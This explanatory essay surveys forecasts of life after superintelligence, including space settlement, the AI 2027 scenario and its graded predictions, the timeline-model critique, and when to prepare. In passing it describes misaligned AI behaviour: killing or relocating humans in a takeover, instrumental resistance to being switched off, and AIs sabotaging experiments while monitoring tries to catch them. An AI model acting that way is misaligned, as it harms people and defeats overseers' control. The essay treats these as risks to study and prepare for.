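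A ban could prevent or at least delay digital minds. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed leaned only slightly towards thinking a moratorium until 2040 would be good. Some wanted the time to prepare, while others worried that after a delay the first digital minds would arrive when more was at stake.

### Much longer lives

No physical law requires people to die at around 80, and bowhead whales can live for about 200 years. Longer human lives would need rapid progress in biology, but not an industrial explosion. People might still not live longer if ageing turns out to have too many separate causes, trials take decades, or patients cannot afford the treatments.

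The published forecasts are much less dramatic than science fiction. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 to 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow. Ninety-five would be a great improvement, but many people already live that long. Life expectancy is calculated from death rates in a single year, so a cure for ageing in the 2090s would raise it far above 95 almost immediately. The median expert therefore seems to think such a cure is less likely than not this century, even if AI surpasses the best biologists by 2030. The panel published no probability for lives of 150 or 200 years.

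Poverty may matter more than invention for many people. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 500,000 deaths from these diseases in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Many forecasters doubted that new drugs would make the difference, because weak health systems already fail to deliver the existing ones.

### Settlement of space

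Spreading to other stars requires the most earlier steps, including building an enormous industry in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first probes could be very light because they would carry no living people, only information and a little machinery to build everything else on arrival. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, enough for every galaxy within reach, would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Physics allows this, but it is far beyond present industry because the energy required equals roughly nine million years of humanity's current use. The calculation also leaves out the energy lost in launching the probes and the problem of stopping them.

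At that speed, a journey to the nearest stars would take about a decade or less, and one to the farthest reachable galaxies about 30 billion years. Machines that can copy themselves reliably after such a trip may prove too hard to build. Countries could also agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System until they had decided how to share what lies there. In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance that galaxy-wide settlement would never happen, for any reason, at more than 50%.

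### Why some outcome can be likely when each one is not

Suppose five outcomes are independent and each has a 20% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one is about 67%. A person could correctly call each outcome unlikely and still be wrong to expect none of them.

Now suppose that all five outcomes require superintelligence, that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and that each outcome has a 20% chance if it does. The chance that at least one happens falls to about 34%. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive should therefore doubt that any of the outcomes will happen, however many there are.

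These numbers are only illustrations, and real outcomes are correlated, some positively and some negatively. A machine-run economy would make space settlement and huge arsenals easier, while an AI that killed everyone would rule out longer human lives. The chance of at least one of the five outcomes would be 20% if they always happened together, even without the extra condition, and 100% if no two could happen together.

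The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the closest thing to a published figure for all such outcomes combined. In April and May, experts rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 24% chance that the impact would be comparable to that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, which is close to the 34% in the example only by coincidence. Experts considered an impact like that of electricity the most likely single result, also at 35%, which would be a very large change but not one that most people would call science fiction.

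### Could a superintelligent world stay familiar?

People may choose not to do what technology makes possible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no industry that clones people. Likewise, people might use superintelligence to cure diseases and make energy cheap, but choose not to build conscious machines, automated armies or interstellar probes.

Governments have already shown some willingness to intervene. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though this did not count toward the forecast because the models were already on the market. Wealth might encourage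 more restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer, and that rivals have less reason to fight when both can expect enormous gains. Superintelligence could also make restraint easier by checking that each side keeps its promises. Countries might then choose to change slowly, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*.

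People may also like ordinary life. Someone who could have anything might still want a house near friends, a football team to support and children who visit. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects average life satisfaction around the world, now 5.44 out of 10, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progresses. This forecast is weak evidence that the world will stay familiar, because satisfaction has stayed flat through large changes before. But it suggests that people adapt to new technology without seeing their lives very differently.

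Restraint is difficult mainly because it has to cover almost everyone. One country that allowed robots to build factories freely could soon have most of the world's industry, and a single launch could begin the settlement of other stars. Preventing this would require inspections in every country for as long as the technology existed, probably with AI doing much of the inspecting. This system might protect ordinary life very well, but it would be a permanent world authority that depended on machines.

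People's preferences are a better reason than restraint to expect daily life to stay recognisable, because people can live as they prefer without everyone agreeing to do the same. The Amish in Pennsylvania, for example, farm with horses within an industrial economy. If a fully automated economy left people safe and gave them a share of the wealth, far more of them could afford to live as they liked, and robots might affect some of them mainly through the prices of goods such as furniture.

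## What can be predicted about life after superintelligence?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence disagree about whether it would bring extinction, dictatorship or an ordinary life with cheaper goods. Vernor Vinge faced the problem of imagining a greater-than-human intelligence as a young writer, long before he popularised the term "Singularity". He had written a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first boosted human. When he tried to write something similar, the science fiction editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

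A writer can make a character stronger or richer than any real person by saying so. But if the character solves a problem no one else could solve, the writer has to think of the solution. Writers can partly get around this by spending a month on a plan that the character makes in a second, but this makes the character seem quicker than the writer without seeming any deeper.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which would be more than a gain in speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought most speculation about superintelligence described only the weak kind, and he could offer only analogies for what would follow the strong kind.

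The first years after AI takes over research may be easier to foresee than later ones. A million fast copies of a good engineer would probably start with projects that good engineers already have in mind. Later projects may be ones that only something much cleverer would think of, and nobody can list those.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Eliezer Yudkowsky refined this idea, arguing that people can still know some things about a greater mind. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict every move it would make, or they could have played just as well themselves by making those moves. But they knew that it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. According to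 Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. The observer would make the same forecast for a machine that picks one of the 20 at random, but should expect Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. A surprising move is probably a blunder if the random machine played it, but probably a strong move that the observer had missed if Deep Blue did.

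This reasoning works only if the observer knows the player's goal. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. Developers today can't be nearly as sure what an AI is trying to do, so an observer might expect a superintelligence to achieve its goals but not know what they are. If people controlled the superintelligence, the observer would have to predict what they would ask for once almost anything was possible, and they might not know that themselves.

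Chess also has fixed rules, whereas in the real world a more intelligent mind could find kinds of move that nobody had thought of. A chess player in 1800, for example, would not have known to check an opponent for a hidden radio. But intelligence matters less when people already know the best move. In noughts and crosses, a child who plays correctly can always get at least a draw, even against a superintelligence.

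### What stays predictable

Superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, some of which limit prediction. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce makes any error about the ball's position about five times larger. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows about 240-million-fold, to the size of the disks. Measuring the position a hundred times more precisely, if that were possible, would add fewer than three bounces to the forecast.

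This limit applies to a machine that only observes the ball. A machine that could also nudge the ball after each bounce could steer it to a target without predicting many bounces ahead. Similarly, a superintelligence might be unable to predict an election years ahead but still able to influence the result.

People can also predict some of an AI's intermediate aims without knowing its final goal. An AI trying to prove theorems and one trying to carve statues would both need electricity, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. Researchers call this overlap in intermediate aims *instrumental convergence*. In Arbital's analogy, engineers who found superconducting cables in a huge alien machine could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

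We can't predict what an AI would do with people just from knowing that it would gather resources. In *AI 2027* the AI kills almost everyone, but Eli Lifland told AXRP that he thinks there is less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans. Keeping them alive would slow its industrial growth only a little, and it could move them somewhere out of the way, such as Antarctica. An AI that cared about people even very slightly might accept the slower growth to keep them alive.

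If there were many AIs with different goals, they would compete for whatever remained scarce. Robots could make buildings cheap but could not make more land, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that good sites would become expensive relative to the buildings on them. Competition might also protect people. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, described an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that AIs would have a reason to respect human property. An AI that robbed people because they were obsolete would set a precedent for a better AI to rob it once it became obsolete too.

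Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so at some point no better AI will come along. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, the protection could break down. The last generation would have no successor to fear, so the one before it could expect to be robbed however well it behaved. It would then have no reason to behave well either, and so on back to the first. The argument for protection is stronger if nobody knows when improvement will end. Even then, it requires that no AI or group of AIs can seize everything.

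People can also predict which decisions would be hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no law can recall every copy. A government that replaced its soldiers with AI-run forces could reverse that decision only if those forces still obeyed it. But a legislature could repeal a bad tax on robots the following year. Lifland expects that in a fast takeoff there may be a moment when a government, a company or a small group of them can decide how the future goes. He thinks that choice would matter more than how many AIs there are later.

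### What detailed scenarios are good for

Lifland told AXRP that the team behind *AI 2027* wrote it because people often predicted "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. People who write a scenario have to fill such gaps, and they may find that they can't. The team spent some time trying to write a happy ending that would still work if two or three months were not long enough to make AI safe. They had trouble making one realistic because it required governments to cooperate in ways they found hard to believe. This showed the team how much their hopes depended on the technical problem being easy, though it doesn't prove that such cooperation is impossible.

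Adding detail to a prediction makes it less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities. The invasion made the story easier to imagine, but both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

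Readers also can't easily tell which details of a scenario reflect careful thought. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills most people about two years after superintelligence arrives. When Filan asked why it waits so long, Lifland gave some reasons but said the team had not thought much about the exact timing, so it would be a mistake to plan on having those two years.

Scenarios are useful for checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent and for working out what it would imply for particular people. They are a poor way to estimate how likely an outcome is, because the same outcome could come about in many other ways.

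### How well have the scenarios done?

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. The *AI 2027* team says he got many things wrong but foresaw training runs costing $100 million, broad controls on chip exports, and models that reason step by step. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take the story for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. People also remember the 2021 story partly because it did well, and nobody has counted the similar stories that failed. The story is still good evidence that a careful writer can sometimes foresee the general course of AI a few years ahead.

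*AI 2027* had a more formal test in February 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
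| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding result is worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the story came out, so AI gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. The closer race could matter more than any of the numbers. Lifland told AXRP that close competition could make companies race harder and would probably shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it. That would matter because much of the plot depends on one company having a far better AI than the public knows about.

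Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure, about 65% of the story's pace, depends on how they weighted the predictions. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They judged most of the story's qualitative descriptions to be on schedule, though they admitted some were already true when they wrote them.

At 65% of the original pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, they expected AI to take over all AI research in 2027. Stretching a timeline by a constant factor works badly when progress speeds up, as it does in this scenario.

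The grades also cover only the most ordinary part of the story, since 2025 had no superhuman coder or robot economy. Good predictions about company revenue are a reason to take the story's forecasts for the next year or two seriously, but they are weak evidence about how an AI would behave once it was smarter than everyone at the company.

### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique of the model. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

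The simpler version of the model uses a measure from METR called the *time horizon*. An AI has a time horizon of one hour if it usually succeeds at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This figure had been doubling every few months, and the forecasters extended the trend until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave a 45% weight to steady doubling and another 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling on that curve takes 4.5 months, the time for infinitely many doublings is

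4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. titotal pointed out that the starting point makes no difference, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day. titotal also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave one of a few months.

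The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data, but it still expects growth to accelerate and now thinks it should have given that possibility more weight. One of its arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling could never reach. Another is that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that could do a thousand years' worth of work would need to learn little more to do two thousand. titotal replies that AI learns from examples, and far fewer examples exist of long projects than of short ones. The argument about infinity is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the curve turns upward in 2027 or 2050.

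The model also contained plain mistakes. Lifland told AXRP that it assumed AI that makes researchers twice as fast would double the rate of progress indefinitely, even though the easy discoveries run out. Correcting the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

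The main weakness is that the most important numbers are judgments, which better code would not have changed. Lifland said the team chose the 10% figure because it seemed roughly reasonable. He was more careful with the later AI Futures Model. He first wrote down how hard he thought it would be to get from one task length to another, without looking at the date this implied, and then chose a curve to match. Filan asked whether someone with other intuitions could just as legitimately get 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem and said that forecasts would remain "loaded based on people's intuitions" until people agreed on a trend to extend.

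A model like this is useful for working out what date follows from a person's beliefs and which belief affects it most, but it adds little independent evidence that the date is right. The forecasters' biggest reason for returning to 2027 in November 2026 was METR's evidence from inside Anthropic, so their return doesn't show that the original equations were right.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. This comparison requires no predictions about new inventions, because it only speeds up the arrival of familiar ones.

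The main lesson of the compressed calendar is that institutions whose timetables don't shrink would have much less time to respond to events. Calvin Coolidge began a four-year term as US president in March 1925. On the compressed calendar, that term would have included the first atomic bomb in early 1927 and the first satellite in spring 1928. Governments took 23 years after Hiroshima to open a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature, and they would have had 27 months to do the same. Even the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, one of the great successes of diplomacy, came 13 years after scientists first raised the alarm, a period that would have shrunk to 16 months.

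Some biological delays would remain even if technology advanced much faster. West German pharmacies began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects before its maker withdrew it four years later. If a century of technological progress were compressed into ten years, pregnancy would still take nine months, during which technology would advance by seven and a half years at the old pace. Doctors could be prescribing several newer drugs of the same kind before anyone saw the birth defects caused by the first.

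The exercise can mislead because it speeds everything up equally, whereas software might advance quickly while medicine waited for trials. It can also overstate how much daily life would change, since much of the change between 1925 and 2025 came from people slowly replacing their houses and raising children who took the telephone for granted. After ten years, most people would still be living in the same homes, and many streets might still look like 1925 even if the laboratories resembled those of 2025.

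Institutions can also move much faster when they have to. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, and AI could help officials draft rules or check compliance. The comparison also leaves out strong superhumanity, since humans invented everything in it.

Imagining decades of progress compressed into a few years is most useful for finding out which procedures would be too slow. A ministry that needs three years to pass a regulation can ask what it would do if 30 years' worth of new products arrived in that time. The answer doesn't depend much on what the products are. The exercise assumes such an acceleration, so it can't show whether one will happen.

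### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role, such as the US president or the head of an AI company. A facilitator describes a situation, the players say what they would do, and the facilitator decides what happens next. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 of these exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. Its reply to titotal compares the scenario to war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which can help armed forces prepare even though nobody expects a real war to unfold the same way.

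Games are good at revealing what an organisation has overlooked. Someone playing a minister may discover that no law allows the government to inspect a data centre, or that two agencies each expect the other to act. One game is enough to find such a gap, because the gap exists whether or not the rest of the game is realistic.

These exercises are much worse at estimating probabilities. If 20 groups out of 25 chose to race ahead with a dangerous AI, that would show how volunteers act when they face no real danger. The result also depends on the facilitator, who decides whether each plan works. The person playing the superintelligence, like Vinge's novelist, can't portray a mind smarter than their own, so the other players practice against an opponent about as clever as they are.

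### What do forecasting surveys and track records show?

A forecasting survey can separate how fast AI will improve from what will follow if it does, which scenarios mix together. In 2025 METR published a pilot study that asked a small group of experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI was to greatly speed up AI research, and what the consequences would be if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel likewise gives separate answers for slow and rapid progress. Two people who disagree about dates may agree about consequences, or the reverse.

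Many of these conditional forecasts will never be scored. If AI improves slowly, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for rapid progress were any good. Forecasters will also have to wait decades to learn anything from a forecast for 2050. People usually become good at forecasting by making many predictions and seeing the results, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to practise on.

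Short-term forecasts of AI do get checked against outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey of forecasts for that year, and Lifland and Kokotajlo report two of the results. Respondents overestimated AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, expecting about half the actual amount. These results are a reason not to assume that forecasters are consistently too optimistic or too cautious about AI.

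The annual State of AI Report has one of the longest public records of AI predictions. Of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That 48% success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how bold the predictions were. Someone who predicted only that companies would release new models would be right every year. To judge a forecaster's skill, readers need the probability attached to each prediction, or another forecaster's answers to the same questions.

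*Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would reach human level by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as undecided, and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind. This error matters for the essay's view of international rivalry, because a country gains less from keeping a leading company's models secret if good models are free to download.

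There are few older predictions about superhuman AI, and the most famous ones have mixed results. I. J. Good wrongly expected it in the twentieth century, while Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 could still prove right. But Vinge also wrote that increasing human intelligence, through better links between people and computers, was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He was probably wrong about that, since AI has so far advanced much faster than anything that makes people themselves cleverer.

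These records suggest that forecasts are most trustworthy when they look only a year or two ahead and concern a quantity people already measure. The records offer much less support for detailed claims about life after superintelligence.

### Early indicators

Measurements taken inside AI companies could show how close they are to doing research without people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14. Some track how much of the work AI does, and others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human checking the work needs and how much it gets. The table shows four, with a reason to be careful about each.

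| What to measure | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI is getting closer to doing the work | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects, and models soon reach the top score |
| Computing's share of the research budget | Whether machines are replacing staff | The company may just be buying chips for a larger training run |
| What AI may do without a person's approval | How much the company trusts AI to act alone | Staff may approve requests without reading them |
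| How often monitoring catches an AI that researchers have told to sabotage experiments | Whether people would notice real sabotage | An AI following such orders may behave differently from one with its own reasons |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. If AI became involved in more of a company's important decisions, that alone could mean the AI had become more reliable. If the number of faults in its work also rose, the company would probably be handing over control faster than it could check the results. Companies may not want to publish such figures, so they suggest giving some of them only to governments or outside auditors.

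Many of the measures would be easy to collect. A company already knows how many researchers it employs and what it spends on computing. Tracking how researchers divide their time would take more effort and could invade their privacy, but it would show whether people are still doing the research or have become supervisors who approve it, which test scores can't show.

These indicators could warn that AI research was about to speed up, but they could not show what a superintelligence would do afterwards. Even the warning might be unclear. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo were already following company revenue, surveys of researchers' productivity, coding time horizons and other tests. They still guessed that by the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

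## Should preparation start now or wait for clearer signs?

Governments, companies and donors may have to decide whether to prepare for superintelligence before they know whether a takeoff is coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may adopt rules that do no good or cause harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

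### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that most of this work should wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he points out that people have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it works. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes his comparison with the year 1500, when people could have done little to learn how to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. Someone in 1500 who feared attacks from the air could not have written useful rules for bombers.

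Hanson expects familiar methods to work on AI too. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would notice quickly and replace it. Firms and armies already guard against coups by their own managers and generals, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders when an owner loses control of a dangerous machine. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people should normally wait until a problem appears in substantial form, and that anyone who wants to start sooner has to show that AI is an exception.

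Rules written early may also rest on wrong predictions about how AI will develop. Some current rules base the precautions a developer must take on how much computing power was used to train its model. Developers have since found that a model can also improve by using more computing power each time it answers, which is not included in the training total.

People who work on a problem later may also have much better help from AI. If AI will soon find promising drugs far faster than people can, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse oppose an "all or nothing" view that extends this argument to every problem except AI safety. On that view, other preparations would be worthless if superintelligence were hostile and unnecessary if it were helpful.

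Money spent on preparation now could instead treat malaria patients, or be invested so that a donor has more to spend later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most charitable money during the intelligence explosion. They suggest that a donor who takes that possibility seriously could plausibly grow their investments 10- to 100-fold. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that in MacAskill's draft, a large donor gives away about 5% of the present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable funding, recommends 30% to 50%.

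Manifund's main reason for giving now rather than saving is that many future donors already own shares in AI, so charitable funding will grow faster than a saver's investments. Suppose $1 million grows to $10 million while total funding for the same work grows 30-fold, and each dollar becomes less useful in proportion. The $10 million would then do a third as much good as $1 million does today. If total funding grew only fivefold, the $10 million would do twice as much good as $1 million does today.

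MacAskill can consistently recommend saving money and starting preparations now, because money keeps its value in a way that some opportunities do not.

### Problems that superintelligence would solve too late

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait. They would leave most of the search for new drugs to AI. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both would probably arrive late in the technology explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in both, in case either affects other problems.

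Other problems could arise before superintelligence can help solve them. If a president or company head used AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, a later superintelligence might be able to restore the old balance of power, but the people who had seized power would control that superintelligence.

Some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each value a share of the world's resources at its square root, so that each extra bit matters less. A guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2. Both countries should therefore want to agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one country has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to agree, because keeping everything is worth 1 and giving away a fifth would leave it with about 0.89.

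AI researchers have a similar opportunity. Companies need them today, so they could make a company change course by threatening to leave together. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

Early choices also affect who gets superintelligent help and what they use it for. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. If such restrictions remained, a regulator could end up negotiating with a company that had far better advice. Developers are now deciding whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician or point out the politician's mistakes, and later systems may inherit those decisions.

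Good advice also wouldn't be enough if leaders ignored it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could already listen to impartial experts, but often choose advisers because they are loyal or familiar. Such leaders might also prefer an AI that agreed with them.

This reply is more convincing about institutions than about technical control. People in 1500 could not have regulated bombers, but England already required the king to get Parliament's consent for new taxes, a rule that still limited the governments that bought bombers four centuries later. A rule requiring several institutions to approve the use of force could be similarly useful, whatever the weapons turn out to be.

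Part of Hanson's technical objection also no longer applies. He wrote in June 2022, before ChatGPT, that people had only vague ideas of what economically important AI would look like. Companies now use AI agents to write most of their code, so researchers can study real systems. They still cannot study a superintelligence, and its design may differ greatly from that of current systems.

### Why a fast takeoff favours an early start

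Suppose a law takes three years to draft, pass and put into effect. If takeoff lasts ten years, legislators can begin when it starts and finish seven years before it ends. To finish by the end of a one-year takeoff, they would have to begin two years before it starts, when the evidence is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce some risks in time.

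Hanson's case for waiting depends on AI advancing gradually. He asks why anyone would prioritize early work on control if AI progresses as smoothly as most technologies have. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* calls the possible speed of AI's rise a huge crux of its disagreement with him.

A fast takeoff does not require one AI to suddenly leap ahead of the whole world, which is what Hanson mainly doubts. Several companies could advance together, each only slightly ahead of the next, and still leave legislators too little time. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, computer engineer Wei Dai also lists reasons to hurry that don't depend on such a leap.

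AI could draft laws and analyse their effects in minutes, but it would not shorten every step. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a requirement for 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay. If a century of technological progress took ten years, about ten months' worth of progress at the old pace would happen during a delay that long.

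Adding people would not help much with steps that must happen in order. For example, countries cannot ratify a treaty until they have agreed on its text. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) lists this "serial depth" among the things that affect when work is most valuable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the host asked MacAskill whether Congress could work around the clock in shifts. MacAskill thought this was unlikely to come close to what a takeoff would require.

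Elections have the same problem. An American president serves for four years, so if takeoff lasts one year, whoever is in office at the start will probably still be there at the end. Voters who care how a president would use superintelligence therefore have to choose one before it exists.

The deadline for preparation may also come before superintelligence does. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, software engineer Steve Newman argues that people must be ready to manage AI smarter than themselves by the time the stage in its title begins. At that stage, AI modestly outdoes people at almost all economically useful work, especially AI research. A company would then depend on research that its staff might not be able to check.

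In *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher arrives only four months before superintelligence, so Newman's earlier deadline would make little difference to a law that takes three years. It would make a large difference if the stage between the two lasts years or decades, as Newman expects. But people would then also have time to practise managing such systems, and accidents could persuade governments to act before AI became too powerful to correct. So Newman's argument moves the deadline forward most in the scenarios where missing it would do the least harm.

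### How much time would remain after a clear sign?

A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose preparation costs 1, there is a 30% chance that people will need it, and it saves 5 if they do. Acting now is worth

0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5

on average. Someone who waits for a clear sign pays only if the need is real, and then gains 5 − 1 = 4, but only if enough time remains to finish. If the chance of having enough time is q, waiting is worth

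0.3 × 4 × q = 1.2q

Waiting is therefore better only if q is more than about 42%. The table changes the assumptions to show how much depends on them.

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 1.2q | 42% |
| 20% chance of need | 0 | 0.8q | 0% |
| 50% chance of need | 1.5 | 2q | 75% |
| Preparation saves 20 | 5 | 5.7q | 88% |
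| Preparation saves 20, 10% chance of need | 1 | 1.9q | 53% |
| Preparation costs 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.44q | 90% |
| Early preparation fits less well and saves only 4 | 0.2 | 1.2q | 17% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that much of the preparation takes few resources and could prevent enormous losses, which favours starting now. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. Hanson thinks the danger is less likely and that early work will be poorly suited to it, which favours waiting. The insurance comparison doesn't address his second point, because insurers already know how houses burn and what repairs cost.

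Eli Lifland forecasts a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance within three years, which gives a rough idea of q. If the automated coder is the clear sign, a three-year project started then would finish in time in about 40% of cases, so waiting would be worth 0.48, almost the same as acting now. A one-year project would finish in time in about 70% of cases, so waiting would be worth 0.84, clearly better than acting now.

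This assumes that everyone recognises the sign at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest agreeing beforehand on what would count, such as AI doing half of machine learning researchers' work. Even that could be hard to establish, given how much researchers disagree about the speedup at Anthropic. If governments argued for a year before acting, a one-year project would finish two years after the sign.

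Companies may also have reasons to prolong the argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that people used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. These examples show that an industry can keep disputing a sign that others find clear, though they don't show that AI is equally dangerous. Casper and colleagues conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks.

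Small early steps, such as gathering evidence or drafting a law, can make waiting safer. Suppose a government spends 0.1 now on drafting a law, so that it needs only one year after the sign instead of three. On Lifland's figures, q rises from 40% to 70%, and drafting now but waiting for the sign to do the rest is worth 1.2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.74. This is better than either preparing fully now or doing nothing until the sign appears.

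People also have to choose which dates to prepare for. If superintelligence is 20 years away, others can do much of the work later, but if it is two years away, only people working now can help. Cotton-Barratt therefore argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that society may be investing too little in preparing for AI that comes soon, even if that is relatively unlikely.

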